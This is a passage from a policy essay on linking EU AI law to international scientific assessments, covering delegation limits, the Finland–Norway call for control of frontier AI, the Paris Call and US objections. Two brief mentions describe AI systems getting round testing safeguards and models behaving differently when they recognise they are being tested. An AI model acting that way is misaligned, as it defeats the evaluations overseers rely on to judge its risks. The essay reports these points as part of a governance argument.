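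The same phrase appears in three other articles, with different legal force in each. The Commission must base its assessment of the EU's progress on at least five kinds of source, including this evidence. It must take the evidence into account when it reports on how the law is working. When it proposes climate legislation for the years after 2030, the evidence is only one of 20 considerations, which also include energy prices and the competitiveness of European industry.

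A recent EU decision shows how much room legislators have to depart from scientific advice. *Scientific advice for amending the European Climate Law* (2025), from the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, recommended cutting net emissions within the EU by 90–95% by 2040, compared with 1990. In March 2026 legislators set a target of 90% but allowed up to five percentage points to come from credits for emission cuts in other countries. The cut inside the EU could therefore be as low as 85%, which is below the board's range. This was legal, but the board's figure was public, so anyone could see how far the legislators had departed from it.

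The climate law comes closest to an automatic update in its provision on forests and soils, which absorb carbon. If the Commission finds that they will absorb much less by 2040 than the target assumes, it must propose measures where appropriate, including a lower target if necessary. Parliament and the Council would still have to vote on any proposal.

The advisory board is also more independent than the EU Scientific Panel. The management board of the European Environment Agency selects its 15 members, but they choose their own chair and decide their own work programme after consulting the management board. They must publish their reports. The Commission appoints the EU Scientific Panel's chair and can withhold some of the panel's opinions. The comparison is a little unfair because climate advisers don't handle companies' secrets, but secrecy doesn't require the Commission to appoint the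 chair.

The IPCC had also existed for 33 years when EU legislators named it in the climate law, so they knew the body they were citing. The UN Panel's members, by contrast, have served for less than a year.

### The case for a closer link

The main argument for naming the Report or the UN Panel in EU law is that much of the evidence applies across borders. A model that can find flaws in hospital software in Singapore can also find them in Spain, and regulators who each commission their own review of the science pay for the same work several times. This argument is stronger for hacking and biological risks than for discrimination or emotional dependence, which vary more with language and local habits.

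Critics can reply that Europeans would lose control of their own rules, since voters can remove the members of the European Parliament who passed the Act but can't remove the UN Panel. This objection is weak against a duty to consider findings, as the 2040 climate target shows, but very strong against an automatic update. Changing the threshold is partly a decision about how much risk people should accept, and the Panel has no mandate to make that decision.

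A second argument is that regional expertise is scarce. The AI Office's safety unit is small, and the African Union and ASEAN have no comparable team. The obvious remedy is to pool scientists internationally. Tying law to their findings would probably help governments outside the EU most. If African ministers write the charter on AI they have discussed, a clause modelled on the climate law would give their regulators a starting point without adding any burden.

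Giving the findings legal force could make them more political. Lobbyists now have little reason to care whether the UN Panel writes that a risk "may" or "is likely to" materialise. If that wording could change a company's legal duties, they would care a great deal, and governments would probably demand line-by-line approval, as they have for the IPCC's summaries. The Panel might then lose the speed and independence that made its findings worth citing.

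Putting a regional board between the assessment and the law, as the climate law does, reduces this danger. The EU Scientific Panel could read the international reports, say publicly where it disagreed and advise the Commission. Anyone who wanted to distort the result would have to influence two groups of scientists. Bengio sits on both AI panels, however, so the second check would be less independent than it looks.

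The third argument, that a single assessment would reduce conflicting rules, is weaker. Governments have shared one climate assessment since 1990, and their climate laws still differ widely. Agreement on the facts would remove some disputes, such as whether a certain test measures hacking ability, but it wouldn't settle how much hacking ability is too much or who should pay for safeguards.

A law that depends on another body's work has to wait for it. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed the EU's high-risk AI rules partly because the standards were late. An annual report is also slow for a field that changes as quickly as AI. Careful drafting solves most of this problem. If a law requires officials to use the best recent evidence, "including" a named report, they can use newer evidence when the report is old and continue their work if its publisher closes.

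### Legal limits on handing over power

EU law limits how much decision-making power legislators could give an outside body. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a levy that the High Authority, the Commission's forerunner, had left two private bodies to administer. The Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, under its own supervision, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

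The Court has since become somewhat more flexible. In 2014 it let an EU agency keep the power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) during market emergencies. The legislation set out in detail when the agency could act, and judges could review its decisions. But the UN Panel, unlike that agency, is not part of the EU. The treaties also let legislators delegate changes to a law's non-essential parts only to the Commission, which is why Article 51(3) gives the Commission the job.

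If an international institution listed particular AI models as dangerous and the EU copied the list, the models' providers could also object that nobody had told them the evidence. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, made this complaint after the EU froze his assets because he was on a UN Security Council list of suspected supporters of terrorism. The Court annulled the measure in *Kadi* (2008), partly for that reason.

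Accounting offers a way around these limits. Companies listed on EU stock exchanges must follow international standards written by a private body in London, but each standard binds them only after the Commission adopts it. In 2004 the Commission left out parts of a standard on financial instruments that many European banks opposed. The same procedure would suit AI thresholds, though it would let companies lobby at both stages. An international body could propose a figure, and the Commission could adopt it by delegated act unless Parliament or Council objected.

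### The call by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint declaration in New York during the UN General Assembly. The signatories referred to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real systems. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reported, citing Politico, that 22 states had signed. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories but covers 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and another signatory is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

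The signatories asked companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also called on UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

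Under this cautious wording, the institution would bring governments together when a model crossed a threshold, but it would have no power to stop the model, and the text doesn't specify who would choose the threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the declaration isn't binding and creates neither an agency nor a global testing regime. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea just because of the UN connection. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20 would take up the idea because they are more focused.

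The nuclear comparison is only partly helpful. Atomic energy inspectors can weigh uranium and check the amount against a country's records. An AI institution could check computing power in a similar way, but dangerous abilities show up only in tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

Von der Leyen's signature shows political support at the top of the Commission, but it doesn't commit the EU to a treaty, because the member states' governments would have to authorise negotiations. Only eight of the 27 had signed at the launch, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands but not France, Italy or Poland. The demand for testing and independent evaluation adds little for companies that have signed the EU's Code, because they have already accepted most of it.

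Countries outside Europe, such as Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Africa, supported the declaration. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argues that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the declaration the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He also welcomed the UN Panel's first brief, published that day, and encouraged outside experts to engage with the Panel. The declaration mentions neither the Panel nor the Report.

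### The Paris Call

The main follow-up so far is a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), about 50 people took part in person or by video, including the US Treasury secretary and leaders from Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. Far fewer signed the resulting text. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the European Commission are not on the list, though the text remains open to others.

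The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, using the existing network of government testers. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. A health ministry in Ghana could then get some of the test results that it can't get from Brussels, depending on how much the companies consider sensitive.

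Paris was a step back from New York on the question of who sets the rules. The signatories committed to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". An authority could recognise an international standard, but each country would make the final decision. The signatories will also study a new mechanism for international cooperation. The Élysée's version of the text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The difference may only reflect a late change, but verification is the part of the September proposal that governments would find hardest to accept.

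Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. Britain plans to make AI a priority of its 2027 G20 presidency, as Støre had hoped. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways.

### The American objection

The United States signed neither text. Two days after the September declaration, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that his government "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that he accepts international dialogue but warns against letting it drift towards global governance.

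Part of this argument is about accountability. Kratsios said that Americans' elected representatives will regulate AI on their behalf, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. This is a strong point because most of the leading developers are American. If every country had one vote in an international institution, governments with no AI industry could impose limits whose costs would fall largely on Americans.

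Kratsios also argues that central control would slow AI's benefits. In February he said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control" (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). In June the State Department proposed an alternative, a Declaration on AI Opportunity, based on partnerships between free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). President Trump objects on competitive grounds. He told the General Assembly that the United States leads China "by a lot" and that he would not hold back growth.

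The administration also says it is acting on safety. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios listed steps including working with developers to test new models, setting up clearing houses to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and clarifying which existing laws police can apply to harmful uses. He concluded that there was no reason to constrain the technology with new global structures.

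The weakness of the accountability argument is that people outside the United States also bear the risks of American models and have no vote there. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to disable two models for users everywhere. Kratsios's principle is also a good defence of the AI Act, since the EU's elected legislators passed it on behalf of their own people. The US government's threats to retaliate when the EU fines American companies are hard to reconcile with that principle.

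These objections all apply to an institution that governs. They are much weaker against a law like the EU's climate law, under which a region's own officials read an international report and then decide for themselves. China, by contrast, doesn't oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it hadn't signed the September declaration. An institution without both countries could still pool tests and set standards, but it couldn't inspect most of the companies that matter.

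### Enforcing the AI Act first

Many Europeans who worry about AI would rather start with the law they have. Researchers and civil society groups have pressed the Commission to use its new powers firmly, and Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN Panel to build on existing laws too.

The best argument for this position is that the Commission already has its enforcement powers, while a new international institution would take years to negotiate. Even the Council of Europe's finished convention still binds nobody. Adding a clause on international findings would also mean reopening the Act, and the last time legislators did that, they postponed the high-risk rules. Companies that want weaker rules would welcome another chance to change the Act.

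The two aims compete less than this suggests. SaferAI, whose Chloé Touzet has argued for focused enforcement, also signed the Paris Call. The weakest useful link between law and international findings needs no new legislation, because the AI Office can endorse the Report or the UN Panel as a source under the Code. This would take an official little time, although someone would then have to check whether companies had read the sources.
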